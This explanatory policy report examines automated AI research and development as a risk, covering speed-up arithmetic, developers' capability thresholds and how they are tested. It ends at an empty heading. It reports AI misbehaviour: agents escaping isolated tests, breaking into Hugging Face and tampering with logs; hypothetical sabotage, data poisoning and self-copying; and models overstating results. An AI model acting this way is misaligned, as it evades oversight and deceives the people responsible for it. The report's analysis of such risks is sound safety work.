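# Automated AI research and development as a risk under frontier AI laws and the EU Code of Practice

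## What automated AI research is and how it could cause harm

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produce new AI models, with little or no human help. The leading developers are working towards it. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 (*Research acceleration*, 2026). Anthropic estimates that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26% of its research and development with only high-level human supervision (cited in Chan, Winter and colleagues, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026). Developers also treat the ability as a danger, because it could make AI improve faster than people can check it.

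Governments have begun to regulate severe risks from the most capable models. The European Union has the AI Act and, under it, the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code", July 2025). California passed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act followed in December. It is doubtful that any of these fits automated AI research well. Chan, Winter and colleagues write that current reporting rules either do not adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or do not specify what companies should measure.

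*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes four stages in the work of making a model. Researchers come up with ideas, such as a new way of filtering training data, and decide which to try. They design an experiment, which means writing code and gathering data. They run it, often across many machines, and watch for failures. Then they analyse the results and use them to come up with the next idea. Successful ideas are used in the large training run that produces the actual model, and developers evaluate what the model can do before, during and after that run.

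AI can take over some of these stages long before others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes models that match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remain far behind them at choosing goals. To track such differences, the research group Epoch AI split the work into six categories and more than sixty tasks. Its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 2, a person still directs and reviews everything. At 4, the AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises and approves.

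Acceleration means that AI progress is faster because people work with AI. It can happen even when every task is in the middle of that scale. Automation begins near the top, where AI replaces the people. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI builds better AI, which then builds still better AI. Writers use this term loosely, and some reserve it for a system that designs its successor with no human help.

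Fully automating AI research would not necessarily lead to runaway self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that it might not follow if each new idea is harder to find than the last or if some other input runs short.

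### Three routes to harm

Dangerous abilities could arrive before the defences against them. Chan, Winter and colleagues give the example of AI that speeds up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads unaided, while a vaccine must still be manufactured, transported and given to each recipient. The gap may be smaller in cybersecurity, because attack and defence are both largely digital and could both move at the speed of AI. Institutions are slow to adapt in every field. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) call the problem adaptation lag in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. They noted in April 2025 that the American and British government institutes assessed models only before external release. Abilities that emerged inside a company could therefore take governments by surprise.

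Automated researchers could also work on safety, which might offset some of this risk, and there is some evidence that they can. Anthropic gave a team of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own with software tools) the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Much safety research has no such scoring rule. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that safety research may be harder to speed up for this reason, especially if models hide their misbehaviour.

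Automation could also weaken human oversight of AI development. Chan, Padarath and colleagues define an oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the research process needs and how much it gets. Automation can both narrow and widen this gap. AI agents leave logs that make their work easier to audit than a person's, and a company can monitor them continuously in ways human employees would not accept. But agents also write more code and make more decisions per day than people can review, and researchers who no longer do the work by hand may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes. A company may also employ fewer researchers or skip reviews to save time.

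The worst case is an AI system that works against its developers. Clymer and colleagues write that such a system might plant dangerous goals in the training data for the next model, falsify a safety experiment, or secretly use computing power meant for research to copy itself elsewhere. This scenario remains hypothetical, but an incident in July 2026 made parts of it less so. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking cybersecurity tests in isolation coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The agents were not doing AI research, but they compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure, and the company paused part of its training for two weeks.

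A third danger is that one company gains a large private lead. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, warned in an August 2026 report that automation inside a leading company could widen the gap between its internal models and those it offers the public, giving it an advantage in business, cyber operations or persuasion. The report calls these risks speculative. However, Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

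Rivals might limit the lead by catching up. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. But the same four months would be a larger gap in capability if progress were faster. If AI advanced ten times faster than it does today, four months would bring as much progress as more than three years do now.

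The three routes to harm depend on speed to different degrees. Defences fall behind only if AI abilities advance quickly, but oversight can weaken even at today's pace because a company hands over the work to AI systems.

### How much faster research could go

Speeding up one part of a job shifts the delay to the other parts. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor *s*, total speed rises by a factor of

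1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Suppose a project would take 100 days without AI. If AI does half the work ten times as fast, that half shrinks from 50 days to 5. The other half still takes 50 days, so the project takes 55 days and is about 1.8 times as fast. If AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast, that part shrinks from 90 days to 9. The rest still takes 10 days, so the project takes 19 days and is about 5.3 times as fast.

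| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Better AI does little to speed up research at a company that has automated only half of the work. Most of the possible gain comes from automating the last few tasks. If people must still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research can go at most ten times as fast, and full automation removes that limit. This is one reason to distinguish acceleration from automation.

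These figures are rough because the formula assumes that tasks are done one after another, with a fixed amount of work in each. Real research teams overlap their tasks and do more of whatever has become quicker to do. The basic effect is still visible in practice. Anthropic reports that human code review became a new bottleneck once its models were writing most of the code.

### When the loop sustains itself

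Amdahl's law gives the speedup from AI of a fixed quality. When AI helps build better AI, its quality keeps rising, and this may lead to a self-sustaining acceleration or progress may slow down.

Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Better software lets the same chips run more automated researchers, or better ones, which then improve the software again. But ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more effort than the last. Economists summarize the balance between these two effects with a number *r*, the returns to research effort, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If *r* is exactly one, efficiency keeps doubling at a constant pace. If *r* is above one, each doubling comes sooner than the one before, and if it is below one, each takes longer and progress gradually slows.

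In the version that Chan, Winter and colleagues use, software quality *A* grows according to

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ,

where *E* is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Under full automation *E* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β), which increases as *A* does only if λ is larger than β. The returns *r* are λ divided by β, so the condition is *r* > 1.

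Estimates of *r* fall both above and below one. Using historical data from three subfields of AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that, at the average of those results, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. This assumes that *r* stays constant and nothing else slows progress. For two of the three subfields, the range of plausible values extends below one. The data also come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the progress credited to better software may have come from more chips.

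*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), a newer calculation, drops the assumption of full automation. In it, the loop sustains itself only if two conditions hold. First, AI has to take over new research tasks quickly enough, or the tasks left to people will limit overall progress, much as in Amdahl's law. Second, the compute needed to run AI has to fall quickly enough, or a fixed stock of chips will be spread ever more thinly over the tasks AI has taken over. The estimated return for taking over tasks is 3.45, well above one. For efficiency it is 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. The loop sustained itself in 49% of the simulations.

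That 49% is unreliable because it depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. The share was zero among the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and 85% among those with the fastest fifth. Published estimates of the rate of improvement differ by a factor of ten, and the companies hold most of the data that would settle the question.

Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, and calculate that each one-point gain would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents arrived. By their estimate, the loop does not yet sustain itself, though they find ample evidence that it has been getting stronger.

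The main objection to a runaway loop is that even a very large number of automated researchers would need chips to run experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily researchers can substitute for computing power, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They found that researchers easily replaced computing power when they measured it as a raw total, but could hardly replace it at all when they measured it as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model. Under the second measure, a loop driven by software alone is implausible. More efficient algorithms do not help, because they increase the effective computing power for experiments and for the frontier model in the same proportion, leaving the number of near-frontier experiments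 unchanged.

Neither answer deserves much confidence. The study had 27 data points, and Whitfill and Wu, lacking better figures, assumed that research computing was one third of training computing for every company in every year. They acknowledge that the pessimistic result could be badly wrong if that ratio changed much over the decade. The limit might also be avoidable, because researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and automated researchers might get better at this. Still, the objection is serious. OpenAI describes computing power as a gating factor that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. Tadepalli's simulations count only the chips that run the automated researchers, not those needed for experiments, so if the objection is right, the 49% figure is too high.

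Even if the feedback loop died out, the one-off speed-up under Amdahl's law would remain, and a fivefold speed-up would be hard for a regulator to keep up with.

### Voluntary frameworks and legal mandates

A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Its central part is a set of capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer says it will apply stronger safeguards or stop. Clymer and colleagues found in 2025 that the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon already addressed AI that improves AI. A framework can change what a company does. In August 2026 OpenAI saw early signs that its model Astra might have reached the "critical" level for cyber abilities in its framework, and restricted the model to more secure research environments. The following week, the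 computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work OpenAI tracked. Most of that computing power moved to work on other models, which the restrictions did not cover. But a voluntary framework leaves the main decisions with the developer, which picks the risks, writes the thresholds, judges whether a model has crossed them and can rewrite the document later.

A legal mandate takes some of those decisions away from developers. It can require a developer to have a framework, follow it and report to a public authority, with penalties for failing to do so. OpenAI says that companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to help build the means to pace automated AI development. The effect of a mandate depends heavily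 on which risks it lists, because listing a risk triggers the duties to assess it, set thresholds for it and report on it. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Automated AI research is not one of them. In California, the legal definition of "catastrophic risk" similarly determines which harms a developer's framework must address. A developer can still set a threshold for an ability that no list mentions, but the law can then at most hold the developer to what it wrote.

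## The thresholds developers set for AI research ability

Some of the thresholds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set for AI research ability depend on whose work a model could take over, and others depend on how fast AI is improving. The same model can therefore meet one company's threshold without meeting another's.

### What the thresholds measure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, sets two tests for AI research ability, and meeting either one crosses the threshold. The replacement test is met if Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The pace test is met if AI capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at double their earlier rate, and the speedup is probably related to the automation of AI research.

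Anthropic uses "double" to mean two years' worth of progress in one year. Suppose that in a normal year developers train with three times as much computing power as the year before and use it three times as efficiently. The effective computing power behind the best models then grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow 9 × 9 = 81-fold in a year, not 18-fold.

Several conditions narrow the pace test. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest pace that Anthropic saw, over at least three model generations, before AI contributed much. It must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to accelerate progress even more if it continues. Anthropic can declare the test met on a forecast alone, because the test covers a doubling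 that Anthropic either observes or expects.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two levels for what OpenAI calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical level when it can fully automate AI research. As evidence of this, OpenAI would accept either an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists or a new generation of models produced in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace kept up for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation was the step from its o1 model to o3, which would take about four weeks at that pace. In a separate document on legal compliance published in May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation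 of its approach.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Version 3.0, from September 2025, had two for machine learning R&D. A model reaches the acceleration level once Google has used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level if it could fully automate the work of any Google team that works on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost. Version 3.1, from April 2026, still has critical levels for machine learning R&D, in a section that now also covers misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

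### One model under three frameworks

A model might double the pace of AI progress at the company that built it but still be unable to replace a senior researcher. It might write nearly all the code and run most of the experiments, while people still decide what to try. Placing such a model on these scales requires a rough estimate of how much faster the researchers must be working.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the answer is probably far more than twice as fast. In Anthropic's example, growth in computing power supplies half of normal progress. If the supply of chips grows no faster than before, all the extra progress has to come from better algorithms. Growth of 81-fold with only three times the computing power requires a 27-fold gain in efficiency, which is three years' worth of algorithmic progress in one. To allow for some uncertainty,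 Cotra uses a range of two to three times the old pace.

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes, for simplicity, that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so that

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power).

With computing power fixed, doubling the pace takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra's final guess is that AI must speed up human researchers about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI speeds them up about twelvefold. Both numbers are uncertain, and if experiments depend on chips as heavily as Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic estimate implies, even a tenfold gain in labour would not double the pace of progress.

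On Cotra's assumptions, the imagined model easily reaches OpenAI's High level, because a tenfold speed-up is worth more than one good assistant per researcher, but it falls well short of Critical. It meets Anthropic's pace test if further acceleration seems likely, but fails the replacement test. Google DeepMind did not put a number on "substantially" in version 3.0, but an earlier version gave doubling as its example, so the model probably reaches the acceleration level. It might also reach the automation level by replacing a group of junior engineers if "any team" means that one team is enough, but not if it means every team.

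| Threshold | What it turns on | Does the model cross it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement test | All research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | No |
| Anthropic, pace test | Twice the earlier pace, plausibly because of automation | Yes, if further acceleration seems likely |
| OpenAI, High | A mid-career engineer's help for every researcher | Yes |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research scientist, or five times the 2024 pace for several months | No |
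| Google DeepMind, acceleration (v3.0) | Progress substantially faster than historical rates | Probably |
| Google DeepMind, automation (v3.0) | The work of any research team, at comparable cost | Probably not |

The frameworks diverge further if the example changes slightly. Suppose the company uses the same model, but ideas have become so much harder to find that overall progress is no faster than it used to be. The model is still at OpenAI's High level, which depends on how much the model helps researchers. It no longer meets Anthropic's pace test, and Anthropic has confirmed that it would not count such a case. It would not reach Google DeepMind's acceleration level either, as worded in version 3.0. But AI would be doing just as much of the research, and people might find it just as hard to check. A threshold for pace is therefore a poor guard against weakening oversight, though it is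 a reasonable one against defences falling behind.

Anthropic addresses part of the oversight problem with a separate threshold. It covers AI systems with enough access, autonomy and capacity for subterfuge that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic expects this threshold to apply first to systems used heavily inside AI companies.

### What happens at the threshold

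Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. At the automated research threshold, it plans to run ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers. It plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems. It also plans to test systematically how its Claude models behave, and to have an internal team that finds more ways round its misuse safeguards than the participants in its bug bounty programmes do. It will report on all of this in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months.

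Anthropic had launched the security projects by April 2026. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal for finding weaknesses in its safeguards on October 6, almost three months early, with an automated system. It compared that system with its bug bounties only on the filters against biological weapons, which is narrower than the plan in the policy.

The recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its models or stealing them. Anthropic thinks this would probably take security close to SL4, the fourth of the think tank RAND's five security levels. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive. It should show that the models are unlikely to cause catastrophic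 harm by themselves, while allowing for the possibility that AI systems have tampered with the evidence. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations, both of which depend on its competitors, so reaching the threshold does not by itself oblige it to stop. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a model over the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if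 a competitor has or will soon have such a model and cannot make a strong safety argument. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in other cases, but it would decide for itself whether to do so.

OpenAI's rules are stricter on paper. It does not deploy a model that reaches a High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and for self-improvement it relies mainly on security controls at that level. At a Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The 2025 text calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified those safeguards. OpenAI's experience with cyber capabilities suggests that this requirement may be weaker than it seems. After OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, training of its Astra-class models slowed but did not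 stop.

Before Google DeepMind releases a model that has reached a critical level, it reviews a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level. In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models at the advanced machine learning R&D levels. It has also recommended heightened security for these levels since February 2025, arguing that society might not be able to adapt to the pace of AI development if such abilities spread without control.

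OpenAI has the firmest response, a halt, but only at a very high threshold. A model could double or even triple the pace of progress without triggering it. Such a model would meet Anthropic's test for the pace of progress much earlier, but the main consequences are monitoring, research and disclosure.

### Competition and changes to the rules

All three companies have kept the option to respond to less careful rivals. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* has the most specific conditions. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had actually changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google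 DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. This argument is serious, but its weakness is that every developer can make it at the same time, each citing the others as its reason for continuing. Anthropic accepts that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough.

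A developer can also rewrite the threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect and record what has changed, but need not give earlier notice. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis from 2026, judged Google DeepMind's update an improvement overall, but found its new governance section thin and noted that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

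### How the thresholds have changed

Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 had a threshold for autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, but no separate threshold for AI research. In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded the replication threshold to a checkpoint that would prompt further tests, and added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development. It reasoned that such AI might improve faster than people could evaluate it, and might be an early sign that models could automate research in other fields.

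In March 2025 Anthropic split the new threshold in two. AI R&D-4 covered models able to fully automate entry-level AI research, and the other threshold covered models able to cause a dramatic acceleration of AI development. Reaching AI R&D-4 obliged Anthropic to identify the most pressing risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic declared that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold.

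Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. The current text has no entry-level threshold and no longer includes the commitment to stop. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, before version 3.0, allowed the company to deploy or even store a model over a threshold only once it had the required safeguards. Anthropic cited the problem of less careful competitors as its reason for the change.

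Anthropic has since revised the research threshold twice. Version 3.0 described AI that compresses two years of progress into one, measured at the 2018–2024 rate. This could mean doubling the pace of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant the former, and described the change as minor. If Cotra's arithmetic is roughly right, the choice mattered a great deal, because doubling the pace of progress would require researchers to be ten times as fast, and a company would reach doubled productivity long before that.

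Under the July revision, Anthropic's threshold is not met if AI makes progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but overall progress is steady or slowing. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and when progress is steady, the gains from AI may only be continuing to offset a slowdown from other causes. That reason is coherent, but the change also made the threshold harder to reach at a time when Anthropic was close to it. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and wrote that it might make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements.

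OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, had a broad category called model autonomy, which combined AI research with a model's ability to survive and copy itself. In April 2025, OpenAI gave self-improvement its own category and moved autonomous replication to a list of abilities that it studies but does not yet treat as meeting its criteria for formal thresholds.

AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* records that the company's framework has covered machine learning R&D since its first version in May 2024. That version gave a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress as its example of significant acceleration. In February 2025 the example became a doubling of AI progress compared with 2020–2024. In September 2025 the company removed the number. It also changed the acceleration level so that a model reached it only after AI development had sped up,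 whereas before it was enough that the model could speed it up. Google DeepMind explained that it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous governance. However, outsiders can hardly check the new threshold, because it depends on the word "substantially".

In April 2026 Google DeepMind added tracked capability levels alongside the critical ones in some domains. In the section on machine learning R&D and misalignment, the tracked level covers stealth and situational awareness, roughly a model's ability to evade oversight and to understand its own circumstances. AI research ability has only critical levels.

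### What the developers have declared

After several months of doubt, Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met its threshold, although it did not attribute this to any existing model. In its August Risk Report, it had estimated that acceleration was below a factor of two. It was fairly confident that causes other than AI explained the 2025 speed-up, though it thought its models had become a key factor in keeping progress fast.

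METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the private version and was less sure. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold.

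Because the estimate is so close to two, whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold depends on the choice of baseline and on how much of the speed-up is credited to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, interpreted its findings differently and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's second report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The evaluators also stressed that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

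Anthropic made the declaration in documents for investors. In early November, it warned in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amendment of November 10, which Zinner quotes, it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It also removed a statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On November 9, in the system card for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

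These statements are compatible, because the pace test covers a company's whole research programme and allows for forecasts. Allowing forecasts makes sense because by the time faster progress appears in test results, the research behind it is already over. Anthropic admitted in its November 2 amendment that it had in the past noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. But forecasts give outsiders little to check. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not name the future models or say how large an acceleration it expects or when, and that its redactions prevented METR from sharing some of the forecasts.

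The declaration also leaves Anthropic's obligations unclear. The policy requires an external review when a Risk Report is heavily redacted and covers "highly capable" models, meaning models that Anthropic concludes have crossed the threshold. If Anthropic has only forecast such a model, it can declare the threshold met without triggering the review requirement. Its promise to delay while it has a clear lead does cover a model it will imminently develop, but only if no competitor will soon have one. In the November 10 amendment, Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications and would report further.

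OpenAI's August 2026 finding concerned cyber abilities, not self-improvement. In August 2025, OpenAI judged that GPT-5 was below the High level for self-improvement. Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither of its machine learning R&D levels. Both judgements are about a year old and concern models the companies have since surpassed, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

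### Other developers

Amazon's 2025 framework set a threshold for AI that could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models. Microsoft's framework from the same year included AI research under a broader category of advanced autonomy. Meta's framework of February 2025 had thresholds only for cyber, chemical and biological risks. xAI's framework of August 2025 addressed malicious use and loss of control but had no separate threshold for AI research. Any of these companies may have changed its framework since.

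METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve developers with published safety policies in 2025, none of them Chinese. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, did publish a risk framework that July with the consultancy Concordia AI, and its researchers tested for risks including uncontrolled autonomous AI research.

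## How developers test whether a model has reached a threshold

Developers use four kinds of evidence to judge whether a model has reached a threshold for AI research ability: benchmarks of research tasks, surveys of their own researchers, records of the work AI does inside the company, and trends in overall AI progress. In 2026 this evidence conflicted. AI agents worked on two real research questions and wrote papers that experts rejected outright, but by autumn Anthropic appeared to be improving its models about twice as fast as before.

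### Task benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Most benchmarks for AI research consist of engineering problems whose results a program can check. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes several. RE-Bench has seven problems in machine learning engineering and compares AI agents with human experts under time limits. MLE-Bench uses 75 contests from Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, and compares agents with the people on the leaderboards. In PostTrainBench, an agent has a fixed time to train a small language model further, and its score depends on how well that model then answers questions. Such tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but they only cover work whose success can be measured with a number.

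METR makes results on different tasks comparable by converting them into a time horizon. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time in a stricter version. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks that take a person about four minutes in March 2024. The horizon of the best models has since been doubling roughly every four months, down from seven.

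Benchmarks are better at showing that a model is below a threshold than that it is above one. To replace engineers, a model must be able to do the engineering, but even one that can may lack other skills the job needs. Developers have therefore used low scores to rule out that a model has reached a threshold. They can't do this once a benchmark saturates, meaning that models solve nearly all of it. *Understanding AI* explained in April 2026 that METR can only put an upper bound on a model's abilities if the model fails some tasks, and that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR could tell that the model was better than its predecessors but not by how much.

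*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had also saturated by August. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with noticeably less confidence. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

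One remedy is to set harder tasks. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method that matched a recent human one they had not seen. Each model's score was the share of the human method's gain that its own method achieved. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models scored higher but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of their ability to invent one. Any test of this kind is useful only for a short time, because the training data of later models soon includes the answer.

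### Open-ended research

Even Epoch AI's test had a metric to improve. Kirgis and colleagues used what they call a shadow evaluation to test the work that benchmarks leave out, such as deciding which hypotheses to try and what evidence would settle a question. They gave an AI agent the central question of a research paper that was not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answer. The researchers who wrote the paper, who had already spent months on the question, were asked to grade the result as they would a conference submission.

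The two papers had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resemble a model's training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage and a separate budget for chips. The authors gave the agents' papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

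The agents handled the engineering well, reviewing the literature, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments with almost no help. Most of the researchers' collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not fix. Instead, their failures came from poor judgement. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of small tests, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. An AI reviewer that the agents could consult rejected every draft, often for the same reasons the human experts later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of starting again. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, the model failed in much the same way.

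Two papers are a very small sample, the graders knew that an AI had done the work, and both companies have since released stronger models. It is also unclear, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, how much progress at a leading company depends on open-ended research. If most of it comes from steadily raising well-defined scores, agents that cannot write a good paper could still greatly speed up AI development.

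Other groups have sent AI-written papers to ordinary blind peer review. In 2025, one of three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance line at a conference workshop. But peer review is inconsistent. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same set of papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer could also submit dozens of papers and report only the ones that were accepted.

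Anthropic has measured a smaller part of research judgement, which is choosing the next step. It took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared the step Claude proposed with the one the human researcher chose. The Next Web reports that Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. This test is closer to real research than a coding test is, but choosing one good step is easier than noticing three days into a project that it needs a new direction, which the agents in the shadow evaluations failed to do.

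### Surveys of researchers

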